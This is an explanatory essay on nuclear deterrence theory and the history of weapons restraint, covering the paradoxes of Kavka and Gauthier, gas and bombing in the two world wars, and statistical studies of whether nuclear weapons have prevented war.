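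### Small wars under a stable balance

Suppose two countries, Northland and Southland, have reached mutual assured destruction. Northland wants a border valley worth 10 to it. It would lose 6 in soldiers and trade by seizing the valley, and 1,000 in a nuclear war. If it sees only a one-in-a-thousand chance that fighting over the valley would lead to nuclear war, its expected loss rises by 1 to 7, so it invades. If both arsenals were vulnerable and their crews nervous, Northland might put the chance at one in a hundred. Its expected loss would then be 16, and it would not invade.

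The stability–instability paradox is the idea that safety from all-out nuclear war makes smaller wars between nuclear powers easier to start. The political scientist Glenn Snyder set it out in 1965. Measures that make nuclear war unlikely, such as well-protected missiles and reliable controls, also make a limited war look less dangerous.

Kahn had described something similar in his article about Berlin. The Soviets had said that they would kill any soldiers the Americans sent and burn any tanks, and that their rockets would deter the Americans from anything bigger. Kahn predicted that American negotiators would hint at a violent response but would be afraid to spell it out, because no specific threat would be credible. In his view, once the United States could no longer accept Soviet retaliation, whatever the provocation, it would in effect have signed a non-aggression treaty, with almost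 200 million Americans as hostages.

The paradox assumes that both sides trust themselves to keep a small war small. If Schelling is right, they shouldn't, and their doubts deter an attack on the valley. As Schelling acknowledged, Snyder himself had stressed in 1959 that a limited war exposes both sides to the risk of a general one. The paradox is therefore a tendency whose strength depends on how likely the leaders think escalation is. This also makes safety measures harder to judge, because two governments that install better safeguards against accidental war reduce the worst danger but may remove some of the fear that was keeping their armies from fighting.

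### Intending to do what would be wrong

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the American philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) asked whether a decent government could sincerely make a threat too terrible to carry out, a separate question from whether the enemy would believe it.

He imagined a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. The country expects the threat to work if it intends to follow through, but its enemy would probably find out if it were bluffing. The harm it threatens is about as great as the harm it wants to prevent, or smaller. Yet if the attack came, the country would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, hold back the world's recovery, and perhaps produce enough fallout to end the human race.

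Most people accept that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. A man who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult is nearly as bad as a murderer, even if no insult comes. By that principle, a country that knows retaliation would be wrong must not intend to retaliate. The British philosopher Anthony Kenny and others used this principle to condemn nuclear deterrence altogether.

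Kavka thought the principle failed here. People usually judge an intention by the act it leads to, because that act is its only important effect. But an intention to retaliate also influences the enemy, and if it deters the attack, the retaliation never happens. The man with the insulting neighbour wants to kill him, or is at least willing to, while the country forms its intention because it wants never to have to retaliate. Kavka argued that forming the intention is right when millions of lives are at stake and the risk of having to carry it out is small, though carrying it out would still be wrong.

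Rational and morally good leaders know that they would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, so they can't sincerely intend to do it. They could give control of the missiles to a machine or to vengeful officers. Otherwise, they would have to make themselves worse people, perhaps through re-education, until they were willing to take revenge on civilians. Kavka concluded that it could be right for good people to try to corrupt themselves, and wrong for leaders who were already vengeful to reform.

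Kavka admitted that such situations would be rare, because bluffing is usually promising. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), Lewis agreed with Kavka's reasoning but thought it had nothing to do with the deterrence that the United States actually practised. A country, he pointed out, may be able to deter simply by leaving its enemy uncertain. Lewis wrote that a missile officer who has formed the intention in order to protect his country "is a man who does right and would do wrong", and he saw no need to reach a single overall judgment of him.

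If good leaders can't sincerely intend to retaliate, as Kavka's puzzle suggests, an enemy who thinks they are good has a reason to doubt their threats. Revulsion then weakens the threat of retaliation, and a government with an evil reputation may deter better than one with a good reputation.

### Gauthier's reply and his retraction

In 1984 the philosopher David Gauthier argued that retaliation could be rational even after the threat of it had failed to prevent an attack. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) reconstructs his argument. Intending to retaliate is rational if it gives the country its best chance of avoiding an attack. But nobody can rationally intend an act they know would be irrational. Retaliating must therefore be rational too, because whether an action is rational depends on whether the plan it belongs to is rational. If this is right, an enemy has reason to believe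 even a perfectly rational leader's threat to retaliate.

The argument looks like wishful thinking, since it would be useful if retaliation were rational. The philosopher Mark Vorobej accepted for the sake of argument that people should act on whatever disposition serves them best. Before an attack, this may be a disposition to retaliate. Afterwards, as MacIntosh explains, it is a disposition not to, because it is too late to deter the attack. A rational leader can foresee this and so can't form the intention to retaliate. Lewis objected more simply that forming an intention today and killing millions tomorrow are different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. The game theorists Steven Brams and Kilgour thought that Gauthier's calculation made sense only if some prior commitment guaranteed that the threat would be carried out, which would require something like Kahn's machine.

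Gauthier later gave up much of his position, but in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) he still defended acting on some inconvenient intentions. He used Kavka's puzzle, in which a donor offers you a million dollars if at midnight you really intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day. Gauthier thought a rational person would form the intention and then drink the toxin, since a million dollars and a day's illness would leave them better off than if they had never formed the intention.

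Someone whose threat fails has gained nothing from it, and carrying it out would leave them worse off. Gauthier therefore concluded that carrying out a single failed threat is normally irrational, but that it can be rational as part of a policy of making threats. Suppose a firm always punishes rivals who cut their prices, and over the years this earns it an extra 50. If a rival cuts prices anyway and punishing it costs 8, the firm can rationally do so, because it is still 42 better off than if it had never had the policy. If punishing the rival would cost 1,000, the earlier gains would not make up for it.

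Gauthier called a threat of this size apocalyptic, meaning that its maker would have to bring utter disaster on herself if it failed. "A rational agent cannot sincerely and wittingly issue an apocalyptic threat," he wrote. His new argument is strongest against a threat to answer a limited attack with all-out nuclear war, since the country would be sacrificing cities that are still standing. It is weaker when the country is already in ruins and can lose little more by retaliating. But retaliating would still gain it nothing, and Kavka's moral objection remains.

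### What "too terrible to use" leaves

If a weapon is too terrible to use, and the enemy knows it, p is zero. Fear of retaliation then can't restrain anyone who has something to gain from an attack. Only revulsion or futility can explain why the weapon goes unused, and neither gives an enemy with tanks much reason not to invade.

Kahn didn't take the phrase literally. He wrote that an enemy might be reasonably certain the Americans would not rationally use their weapons, but could not be sure they wouldn't use them by accident, irresponsibly or in desperation. Kenny observes in *The Logic of Deterrence* that people who agree that no sane or moral war could involve these weapons recommend opposite policies. Some want to get rid of them, while others want to keep and modernise them as the only safe way to prevent a nuclear war. For the weapons to deter, the enemy must believe that somebody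 might use them.

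## What happened with machine guns, poison gas and bombers

Armies used machine guns, poison gas and bombers almost as soon as they had them. Machine guns and bombers then became ordinary equipment, but gas did not. The great powers fired tens of millions of gas shells in the First World War. In the Second World War they kept their gas in storage, even while they bombed each other's cities. Anyone who thinks horror restrains governments has to explain why it stopped them from using gas but not from bombing cities.

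### Maxim guns against spears

In 1893 the British South Africa Company, a private company with a royal charter, invaded the kingdom of the Ndebele in what is now Zimbabwe. The British called these people the Matabele. The company's main column had about 700 men and a few Maxim guns. On 25 October several thousand Ndebele attacked it near the Shangani river. By the usual estimate, about 1,500 Ndebele and four of the company's men died.

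Gatling's 1863 sales text had predicted that troops would not fight on such unequal terms. The Ndebele attacked again a week later and again lost heavily. In December they killed 34 men of a patrol that had ridden ahead without a Maxim. The company won the war, but the Ndebele rose against it in 1896, although they knew what its guns could do.

The guns mainly affected the company's calculations. It could hardly have paid for an army large enough to conquer a kingdom with rifles alone, but it could afford 700 men. A few men with machine guns could do the work of many, as Gatling had said, so starting a war became cheaper.

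The best-known battle of this kind took place at Omdurman, near Khartoum, on 2 September 1898. Herbert Kitchener had led an Anglo-Egyptian army up the Nile to destroy the Mahdist state, which ruled most of Sudan. British Battles' *Battle of Omdurman* puts the army at 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese troops, with 20 Maxims on land and 24 more on river steamers. The Khalifa, the Mahdist ruler, had about 50,000 men, most carrying spears, swords or outdated rifles.

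Kitchener's army had 48 dead and 434 wounded. EBSCO's *Battle of Omdurman* gives about 10,000 Sudanese casualties, while Weapons and Warfare estimates 10,000 killed and as many wounded. On the higher estimate, one in five of the Khalifa's men died, compared with about one in 540 of Kitchener's. Rifles and artillery did much of the killing, but people remembered the Maxims. In an 1898 comic poem by Hilaire Belloc, a character says, "Whatever happens we have got / The Maxim Gun, and they have not."

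These battles are evidence against Gatling's sales text, but not against Nobel, because he wanted both armies to be able to destroy each other. They also show how little revulsion restrained the side with the guns. The victory at Omdurman made Kitchener a national hero, and the outcry in Europe was over a British bullet rather than the machine guns.

### What the Hague Conference banned

The smokeless-powder rifles of the 1890s fired bullets that seemed to leave clean wounds, which doctors could treat more easily. Cambridge University Press' *When is a bullet too deadly to use* (2026) describes a short-lived hope that such bullets would make war more humane. Inventors soon found ways to make them do as much damage as older bullets. Britain was the first country to issue expanding bullets of the new type and used them in India and Sudan. People called them dum-dums, after the Indian arsenal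 that first made them.

In 1899 delegates met at The Hague for a peace conference that Tsar Nicholas II had proposed. He spoke of international morality, but his government also wanted to avoid paying for the new quick-firing artillery that Germany and Austria-Hungary had acquired. The delegates banned expanding bullets and projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. They also agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, but they did not ban machine guns.

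The British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, said that soldiers needed expanding bullets against "savage races", because an ordinary bullet might not stop a determined man charging at them. This shocked some other delegates. But Friedrich von Esmarch, a German surgeon who had appealed for the ban, also thought such bullets were perhaps excusable against "fanatical barbarians". He feared their use in European wars. Ardagh also argued that the German experiments behind the outcry had used a different bullet. The ban passed anyway, and The Spectator reported that Ardagh and his American colleague were "in a minority of two".

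The Hague Peace Conference's *Declaration on the Use of Bullets Which Expand or Flatten Easily* was binding only in a war between countries that had accepted it, so an army could fire dum-dums at Sudanese or Afghan fighters in colonial wars without breaking it. This makes Britain's refusal to sign harder to explain. One reading is that Britain also wanted the bullets for a European war, to make up for its small army, and used the argument about colonial wars to hide this.

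The other governments gave up little, because few of their armies used expanding bullets in combat. William Conant Church, who edited an American military journal, attacked their motives that September in an editorial titled *Peace Conference Hypocrites*. He complained that Russia was winning praise for its anger about the dum-dum, although an English writer thought the latest Russian rifle bullet was far more cruel.

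Britain accepted the bans on expanding bullets and gas in August 1907 (UK Foreign Office, *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague*, 1907). When war came in 1914, each side accused the other of using illegal bullets. *Expanding Bullets* (Cornish, 2015) explains that ammunition had changed so much by then that people could no longer agree on which bullets were illegal. Armies have mostly avoided expanding bullets since, although police forces use them regularly.

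### Why Bloch's war happened anyway

Bloch was largely right about what would happen on the battlefield. By the end of 1914 the armies in France and Belgium had dug trenches, and neither side moved the line far for more than three years. On 1 July 1916, the first day of the Battle of the Somme, the British army suffered more than 57,000 casualties, including over 19,000 dead, and gained little ground. Artillery caused more of the war's casualties than machine guns did, but Bloch had expected it to be terrible too.

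Bloch's political forecast was less accurate. 1914-1918-Online's *Imagined War* quotes his prediction of "a catastrophe which would destroy all existing political organisations". The Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires all fell, but the British and French governments survived. Russia, which he had expected to do best because it could feed itself, had the first revolution. It began in Petrograd, where people were queuing for bread because the railways could not bring enough grain to the cities.

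In *Men against Fire* (1984), the historian Michael Howard examines why such forecasts did not stop governments from going to war. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Japanese infantry captured Russian trenches protected by machine guns and barbed wire, but lost huge numbers of men. European officers concluded that an attack could still succeed if the soldiers were brave enough and their country could accept the losses. Many came to treat heavy casualties as a sign that a nation deserved to be a great power. More evidence of how deadly rifles were would not have changed their minds, because they already expected attackers to suffer terribly.

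Many soldiers also agreed with Bloch that a modern economy could not survive a long war, but they took this as a reason to win a war quickly rather than to avoid it. Alfred von Schlieffen, the former head of the German general staff, argued in 1909 that long wars had become impossible because countries depended on uninterrupted trade and industry. He therefore wanted German armies to attack at once and destroy the enemy's forces.

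German leaders also thought waiting was dangerous, because they expected Russia to be much stronger by about 1917. Many young men were prepared for war as well. HistoryNet reports that one Oxford undergraduate in three belonged to the officers' training corps by 1914. These students were ready to fight, though they may not have expected a war that summer. The War Office had arranged in 1912 to take over some of the university's buildings.

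Once the war had started, governments could see their losses, and they had four years to make the concessions that Jervis thought a slow war allows. But the losses made compromise harder, because people wanted a victory to justify them. Generals also kept hoping that some new weapon would break the deadlock.

### Gas in the trenches

The first attempts to use gas failed. French soldiers threw tear-gas grenades in August 1914, but the gas blew away. In January 1915 Germany fired 18,000 tear-gas shells at Russian troops in Poland, but the cold turned the gas to liquid.

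On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the enemy trenches. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, count 6,000 French troops killed or injured. Others fled, leaving a gap in the line. The German army made little use of the gap, partly because its soldiers were reluctant to walk into the gas.

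Britain and France protested that Germany had broken the Hague ban. The German government replied that the ban covered only gas fired in projectiles, and that its soldiers had released this gas from canisters. It did not mention the gas shells it had already fired. A few months later, British troops released chlorine at Loos, but the wind blew some of it back over them. Both sides soon went back to firing gas in shells, and had fired about 66 million by the end of the war.

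Gas attacks continued after both sides could retaliate, so fear of retaliation wasn't enough to prevent them. Scharre and Lamberth think this was because nobody in 1915 knew how little gas would achieve. Germany also feared that France would use it first, and false American newspaper reports of a French poison-gas shell may have added to that fear. In the inequality, B was very large because gas might win the war. Even if retaliation in kind is certain, it may not deter a government that hopes to win before it comes.

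Gas did not win the First World War for either side. Armies issued masks, and gas killed few soldiers who had protective equipment. Scharre and Lamberth estimate that it killed 90,000 people, about 0.5 per cent of the war's 17 million dead. It did the most harm to people without protection, and by the 1930s many Europeans feared that gas bombs would fall on their cities in the next war.

### The bomber scare

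Aircraft had already attacked cities. In the first weeks of the war, a German airship bombed Liège, in Belgium, and killed nine civilians. Raids on Britain killed about 1,400 people during the war, far fewer than the 700,000 soldiers from the British Isles who died, but they made a lasting impression on the public and the government. After the war, the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet predicted that bombing cities would destroy social order so completely that people would force their governments to surrender. Hiram Maxim had similarly claimed that his gun would shorten wars.

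British leaders took the danger seriously. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister and then a senior member of the government, warned the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". *The bomber will always get through*, an article about the speech, also quotes him as saying that "the only defence is in offence", by which he meant killing more women and children than the enemy did, and faster. Britain invested heavily in bombers.

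In 1937 officials on the Committee of Imperial Defence, which planned for war, expected a German air attack to last sixty days. They also expected about fifty casualties for every ton of bombs. Their total implies about 600 tons a day:

60 days × 600 tons × 50 casualties = 1,800,000

A third of these people would be dead. Later estimates were worse. Airminded's *The expected holocaust* lists official forecasts from about 1938, including that 3,500 tons of bombs would fall on London in the first 24 hours and that each ton would kill 24 people, which would mean 84,000 deaths on the first day.

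These forecasts affected policy in September 1938, when Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. Workmen dug trenches in London parks, and the British government handed out some 38 million gas masks. The prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told his cabinet that while flying home over London he had imagined a German bomber following the same course. At Munich, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the territory.

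Historians give other reasons for the agreement, including Britain's small army and a public that did not want to fight over Czechoslovakia. But fear of bombing did help prevent a war in 1938 by making Britain readier to give in to Hitler. Britain declared war on Germany in September 1939, eleven months after the agreement, even though its officials still expected an enormous number of casualties.

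The forecasts were far too high. About 60,000 British civilians died from enemy attack in the whole war, fewer than the 1938 figures imply for the first day. The forecasters overestimated both the strength of the German air force and the number of people each bomb would kill.

### How restraint ended in 1940

When the war began, President Roosevelt asked the European governments not to bomb civilians. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw heavily, arguing that the 1907 Hague rules protected only undefended cities. Poland could do little in return and carried out only one air raid on Germany during the campaign.

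Germany was more careful with Britain, which could retaliate. Hitler ordered his forces not to provoke an air war, and reserved for himself the right to order terror attacks in reprisal. In the first eight months of the war, Britain attacked German ships but mostly avoided bombing targets on land in Germany because of the risk to civilians.

The restraint weakened after May 1940, when German aircraft bombed Rotterdam. The raid killed about 1,000 people, but Allied newspapers reported 30,000. Britain began bombing military targets in German cities, including oil plants, railways and factories, but its bombers were so inaccurate that they hit much else. On 24 August several German bombers lost their way at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply. Hitler publicly threatened to destroy British cities, and Germany began the Blitz, its bombing campaign against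 London and other cities.

Scharre and Lamberth conclude that each government believed it was retaliating for what the other had done, and that neither suddenly decided that bombing civilians was in its interest. They think the rules made this likely, because bombers were allowed to attack a factory but not the houses around it, and an enemy could not easily tell a missed target from a deliberate attack on civilians.

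In *Cooperation under Fire*, the political scientist Jeffrey Legro examines attempts during World War II to limit the bombing of civilians, submarine attacks on civilian ships and chemical weapons. He attributes the results mainly to what each country's armed forces already wanted to do. According to Wikisum's *Military culture and inadvertent escalation in World War II*, Hitler had ignored similar mistakes by British bombers because the German air force was less interested in bombing cities. Churchill answered the German mistake over London immediately with raids on Berlin, the sort of campaign the Royal Air Force had spent the 1930s preparing for.

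This explains well why one accident led to escalation when earlier ones had not. It explains the Blitz less well, because the German air force had built its plans around supporting the army but still turned to bombing London. Scharre and Lamberth's emphasis on anger and retaliation fits that decision better. Britain also had few other ways to attack Germany in the summer of 1940, whatever its air force preferred.

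Contrary to Douhet's prediction, people did not force their governments to surrender, even though bombing destroyed large parts of more than twenty German cities and killed hundreds of thousands of civilians. Both sides could keep bombing for years because it was less decisive than its supporters had hoped and less deadly than British officials had feared.

Rules about submarines broke down even though they were clearer. The traditional law required a warship to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and to make sure the crew was safe. But a submarine was in great danger on the surface and had no room for another ship's crew. In the First World War, Britain made the rules harder to follow by arming its merchant ships and telling them to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. Germany followed the rules at first, then alternated between attacks and restraint, and began unrestricted submarine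 warfare in 1917.

In 1936 Germany agreed to the same rule for submarines, but a German submarine sank the British liner *Athenia* on the day Britain entered the war. Legro thinks British leaders did not respond in kind because their navy had little interest in using submarines against merchant ships. Germany still soon dropped the remaining limits, because submarines were one of its best weapons against an island that depended on imports.

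### Why gas stayed in storage

Britain, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas during the Second World War. Apart from a few isolated incidents in Poland, which may have been accidents, none of them used gas on the battlefield in Europe. The four common explanations are fear of retaliation, the limited usefulness of gas, unprepared armies and a norm against using it.

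The choice of victims is good evidence that fear of retaliation limited the use of gas. Italy used gas against Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Japan used it against China, because neither victim could retaliate with gas. Germany murdered huge numbers of people with gas in its extermination camps, but did not use it against armies that could retaliate. The United States considered using gas to invade Japan when Japan had little ability to strike back. The extermination camps make it hard to believe that Hitler had any general objection to gas, though some people attribute German restraint to his injury by gas in 1918.

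Leaders could also misjudge what the enemy could do. German chemists had discovered nerve agents, which are far deadlier than mustard gas. Hitler's advisers told him that the Allies probably had them too, so Germany may have held back partly because it feared weapons the Allies did not have.

Retaliation alone does not explain why gas went largely unused in Europe in 1939–45, since both sides could retaliate for most of 1915–18 and still used it. Scharre and Lamberth think commanders held back because they now knew how little gas could achieve. When both armies have masks, neither gains much from a gas attack, so B is small and even an uncertain reply is enough to deter one. Gas still had some military value because masks made it harder for soldiers to see, breathe and shoot, but an army that used it would soon have to wear masks as well.

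Legro puts more weight on what armies were ready to do. The German army wanted to advance quickly, and gas would have slowed it down. The British air force preferred explosives. Both sides therefore ignored events that could have given them an excuse to use gas. In December 1943, for example, German bombers attacked the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas. The gas injured hundreds of people, but neither side began a chemical war.

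The norm may be part of the reason armies were unready to use gas. Officers who think a weapon is dishonourable are unlikely to train their troops much with it, and may later say they cannot use it because the troops are untrained. Tannenwald makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons in Korea. The argument is just as hard to test for gas, because gas was also slow and awkward to use, which would have put officers off anyway.

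The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, but many governments accepted it while reserving the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first. The United States and Japan had not ratified it. The norm against gas was clearly too weak to protect people who could not retaliate, and Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded. The norm may have mattered more by giving both sides a simple rule. Schelling pointed out that "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom, while "no gas" is easy to understand without negotiation. Leaders could also keep gas in central stores, which made a junior officer less likely to break the rule by mistake.

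Fear of retaliation probably did the most to prevent gas attacks, since it best explains who was attacked with gas and who was not. But it worked only because armies expected so little advantage from gas. If the German general staff had believed in 1940 that gas would win the war in a month, fear of British retaliation might not have stopped them, just as fear of retaliation had not stopped gas attacks in 1915.

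Scharre and Lamberth similarly argue that governments weigh any weapon's horror against its military value, and that the value usually matters more. They compare gas with nuclear weapons, which are much more horrible but so effective that governments have refused to give them up. They also think clear rules and visible violations make restraint easier. One weakness in this approach is that people often judge a weapon's value after they know whether armies used it. After the First World War, General Amos Fries, who led the American chemical service, still thought gas was as fair a weapon as the machine gun and that civilised nations should not hesitate to use it.

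### Five conditions of restraint

These cases suggest five conditions that make restraint more likely:

- Both sides are vulnerable.
- Use is a distinct act.
- A breach is visible.
- Use brings little gain.
- Humans control the weapon.

For the weapons discussed here, the last condition is mostly a question of whether leaders could control the soldiers who used them.

The table applies the conditions to each case. An asterisk marks a condition that did not match the outcome, either because it was met and restraint still failed or because it was not met and restraint mostly held.

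| Case | Both sides vulnerable | Distinct act | Visible breach | Little gain | Human control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxim guns in Africa, 1893–98 | No | No | Yes* | No | Yes* | Used |
| Machine guns, 1914–18 | Yes* | No | Yes* | No | Yes* | Used |
| Expanding bullets, 1914–18 | Yes | Partly | No* | Yes | No* | Mostly avoided |
| Gas, 1915–18 | Yes* | Partly | Yes* | Unknown at first | Yes* | Used |
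| Gas in Ethiopia and China | No | Yes* | Partly | No | Yes* | Used |
| Gas in Europe, 1939–45 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly avoided |
| Bombing of British and German cities, 1940 | Yes* | No | Partly | Disputed | Partly | Restraint failed |
| Submarines against merchant ships, 1939 | Unequally | Yes* | Yes* | No | Partly | Restraint failed |

These conditions were drawn from a small number of cases, so it is not surprising that they fit those cases fairly well. Even so, there are exceptions. Mutual vulnerability did not prevent the use of machine guns, gas in 1915–18 or the bombing of cities, so it is not enough by itself. Visible use and human control did little to restrain leaders who wanted to use the weapon.

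Armies mostly avoided expanding bullets, even though a soldier could make one without orders by filing down the tip of an ordinary bullet, and doctors could not always tell which kind had caused a wound. Armies probably avoided them because they offered so little advantage in a European war.

The expected gain comes closest to predicting the results, but governments often judged it badly. In 1915 some commanders thought gas might break the deadlock, and in the 1930s many airmen thought bombing could end a war quickly. By 1939 governments understood much better what gas could do, because their armies had used it against each other for more than three years.

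## What the evidence shows about nuclear weapons and peace

No two countries have fought each other with nuclear weapons, as some have with gas, so researchers have to study nuclear restraint indirectly, through war statistics, attacks on nuclear-armed countries, opinion surveys and false alarms. Most of this evidence is weaker than people who cite it think.

### Eighty-one quiet years

If r is the chance of nuclear war in any one year, and r never changes, the chance of getting through n years without one is

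(1 − r)^n

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without a nuclear war | Chance of at least one in the next 81 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 1% | 44% | 56% |
| 3% | 8% | 92% |
| 5% | 2% | 98% |

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5 per cent and fairly strong evidence against 3 per cent, but hardly any evidence against 1 per cent. If someone in 1945 thought yearly risks of 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent equally likely, 81 years without nuclear war should lead them to think the lower figure about twice as likely. That still leaves a one-in-three chance that the yearly risk is 1 per cent, which would make a nuclear war in the next 81 years more likely than not.

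The risk has surely changed from year to year. If all the danger since 1945 had come from five crises, each with a 10 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of avoiding nuclear war in all five would be 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. The other seventy-six years would then provide no evidence about how the next crisis will end.

The arithmetic doesn't favour any one explanation of the record. Fear of retaliation, the taboo or the loss of interest in war that Mueller describes could have kept r low, or r could have been fairly high and the world lucky.

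### Whether large wars have become rarer

Brodie and Waltz expected the bomb to prevent large conventional wars as well. This is hard to check because wars vary so much in size that long gaps between large ones can occur by chance. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines that people's heights varied in the same way, with the average unchanged. Most Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking along a line of these people would pass many tiny ones in a row, and might wrongly conclude that there were no giants left.

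Clauset, a computer scientist, tested whether the peace since the Second World War could be a run of this kind. His data, first analysed in a 2018 paper, cover 95 wars between countries from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He classed the largest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large wars. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, one every 6.2 years on average. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, one every 12.8 years.

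He then used a computer to generate imaginary histories. Each war kept its real starting year but received a size drawn at random from the whole record, so no period tended towards larger wars. About 62 per cent of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as 1940–2003, so by this measure the peace is unremarkable. About 11 per cent contained a stretch as violent as 1914–39.

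The peace since the Second World War would have to last much longer to stand out from chance. In University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018), Clauset compares this to asking how long a coin must keep landing mostly tails before it looks biased. He estimates that the post-war pattern would need to continue for another 100 to 140 years. Even if no large war had begun anywhere after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter.

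For a question about nuclear weapons, the 62 per cent figure makes the peace look too ordinary, because it counts a quiet stretch anywhere in 181 years. Brodie predicted in 1946 that the bomb would prevent war, so the starting date was fixed almost in advance. The 24 large wars in the whole record imply about 8.5 in any given 64 years. If wars began at random, the chance of five or fewer in that time would be about 15 per cent. This rough calculation makes chance a less plausible explanation but doesn't rule it out.

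Clauset's test is also an imprecise test of deterrence because it treats the world as a single system. He suggests that more wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia may have offset fewer in Europe, but no theory of nuclear deterrence implies that the bomb should have prevented the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s. Because there have been so few large wars, he can't rule out a change after 1945, though he thinks it can't have been dramatic.

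Other statisticians do find a change. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) used a computer to divide the record where the wars before and after differed most, with a penalty for each extra division to keep it from reacting to every fluctuation. They found breaks around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994. Such breaks are hard to detect, and most of the standard methods they first tried on artificial data missed the one break it contained. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) also concluded that 1950 was the most likely date for a change, but Hjort told Apollon, a University of Oslo magazine, that it could have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

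Part of the disagreement is about how to measure the size of a war. Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the decline of war*, counted battle deaths per 100,000 people in the world, and for some definitions of a large war they could reject the hypothesis of no change. On that measure, a war that killed a million people in 2000 was about a fifth as large as one that killed a million in 1850. Deaths relative to population are the right measure of one person's risk of dying in war. Clauset objects that this measure makes violence appear to decline whenever the population grows, and there is little evidence that doubling Canada's population would enlarge a war in Yemen.

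A break around 1950 would fit fear of nuclear retaliation and Mueller's explanation, the memory of the Second World War, equally well, because both date from the same years. The breaks that Fagan and colleagues found around 1910 and 1994 need another cause.

### Comparing pairs of countries

Researchers can get closer to the effect of nuclear weapons themselves by comparing pairs of countries that both have them with other pairs. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) found that the odds of war dropped steeply when both countries had nuclear weapons. When only one had them, disputes and wars were more likely. Rauchhaus also found that nuclear pairs took more risks in smaller disputes, as the stability–instability paradox predicts.

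In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) reanalysed data from an earlier study, which had implied that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war with each other than other pairs of states. They found no statistically significant difference, meaning that chance could explain any gap.

Bell and Miller (2013) attributed the huge number to a computational error. They added that nuclear-armed countries have other reasons not to fight each other: war between great powers is expensive even without nuclear weapons, and most of these countries aren't neighbours. They also disagreed with Rauchhaus about smaller clashes, because some pairs were already hostile before they had nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan had fought three wars by 1971, so their later clashes need not be a result of nuclear weapons. Once Bell and Miller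 took earlier conflict into account, nuclear pairs did not appear more prone to small clashes than other pairs.

The record is too short to support a figure in the millions. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) counts 44 nuclear pairs between 1954 and 2010. Counting each pair once for every year in which both countries had the bomb gives 1,115 pair-years. If similar pairs without the bomb went to war once in every thousand pair-years, and the bomb made no difference, the chance of no war at all in 1,115 pair-years would still be about a third.

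The number of wars between nuclear powers also depends on whether researchers count the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil, in Kashmir, as a war. The usual threshold is 1,000 battle deaths. The University of Alabama's *You Don't Need to Analyze International Conflict by Just Confrontation Onsets* explains that the deaths at Kargil reach about that number only when researchers add up a long series of small engagements.

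Bailo and Goldsmith think both studies relied on poor comparisons. Most of the 13,813 pairs of countries without nuclear weapons are like Tanzania and Turkey, which have nothing to fight about. Of the 44 nuclear pairs, 25, including Britain and France, are also poor tests because they had no conflict in the data. Bailo and Goldsmith therefore built an artificial twin for each of three hostile pairs, using a weighted mixture of other pairs with a similar record of conflict before both sides had the bomb. They then compared how much each pair and its twin fought afterwards. India and Pakistan fought more than their twin. China and India did not fight more than theirs, and neither did North Korea and the United States, although the last pair had few years of data.

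Bell and Miller also found that pairs of countries in which only one has nuclear weapons were more prone to low-level conflict but not to war, and suggested that new nuclear powers take an interest in more places. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) reanalyses their data and finds this effect fragile. It finds firmer evidence that other countries are less likely to start military disputes with nuclear-armed ones. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, likewise found that opponents of nuclear powers held back from violence in crises between 1945 and 2000, though crises were about as common. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, found nuclear pairs significantly more likely to fight indirectly, a form of conflict that earlier datasets had mostly missed.

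Rauchhaus's original result would have strongly supported fear of retaliation as the explanation for peace. Bell and Miller's correction gives some support instead to Mueller's argument that these countries had other reasons to avoid war. But failing to find an effect among 44 pairs falls far short of showing that there is none, and Bell and Miller allow that the bomb may still deter wars of conquest. The studies of who starts disputes and who turns to violence are better evidence for a modest version of the retaliation explanation.

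### Attacks on countries that have the bomb

Nuclear weapons have not made their owners safe from attack.

| Attack | What the attacker did | How the fighting went |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt and Syria on Israel, 1973 | Invaded land that Israel had occupied since 1967 | Using conventional forces, Israel pushed the Syrians back and surrounded part of Egypt's army, but Egypt still held ground east of the Suez Canal at the ceasefire |
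| Argentina on Britain, 1982 | Seized the Falkland Islands | Britain sent a fleet and retook them |
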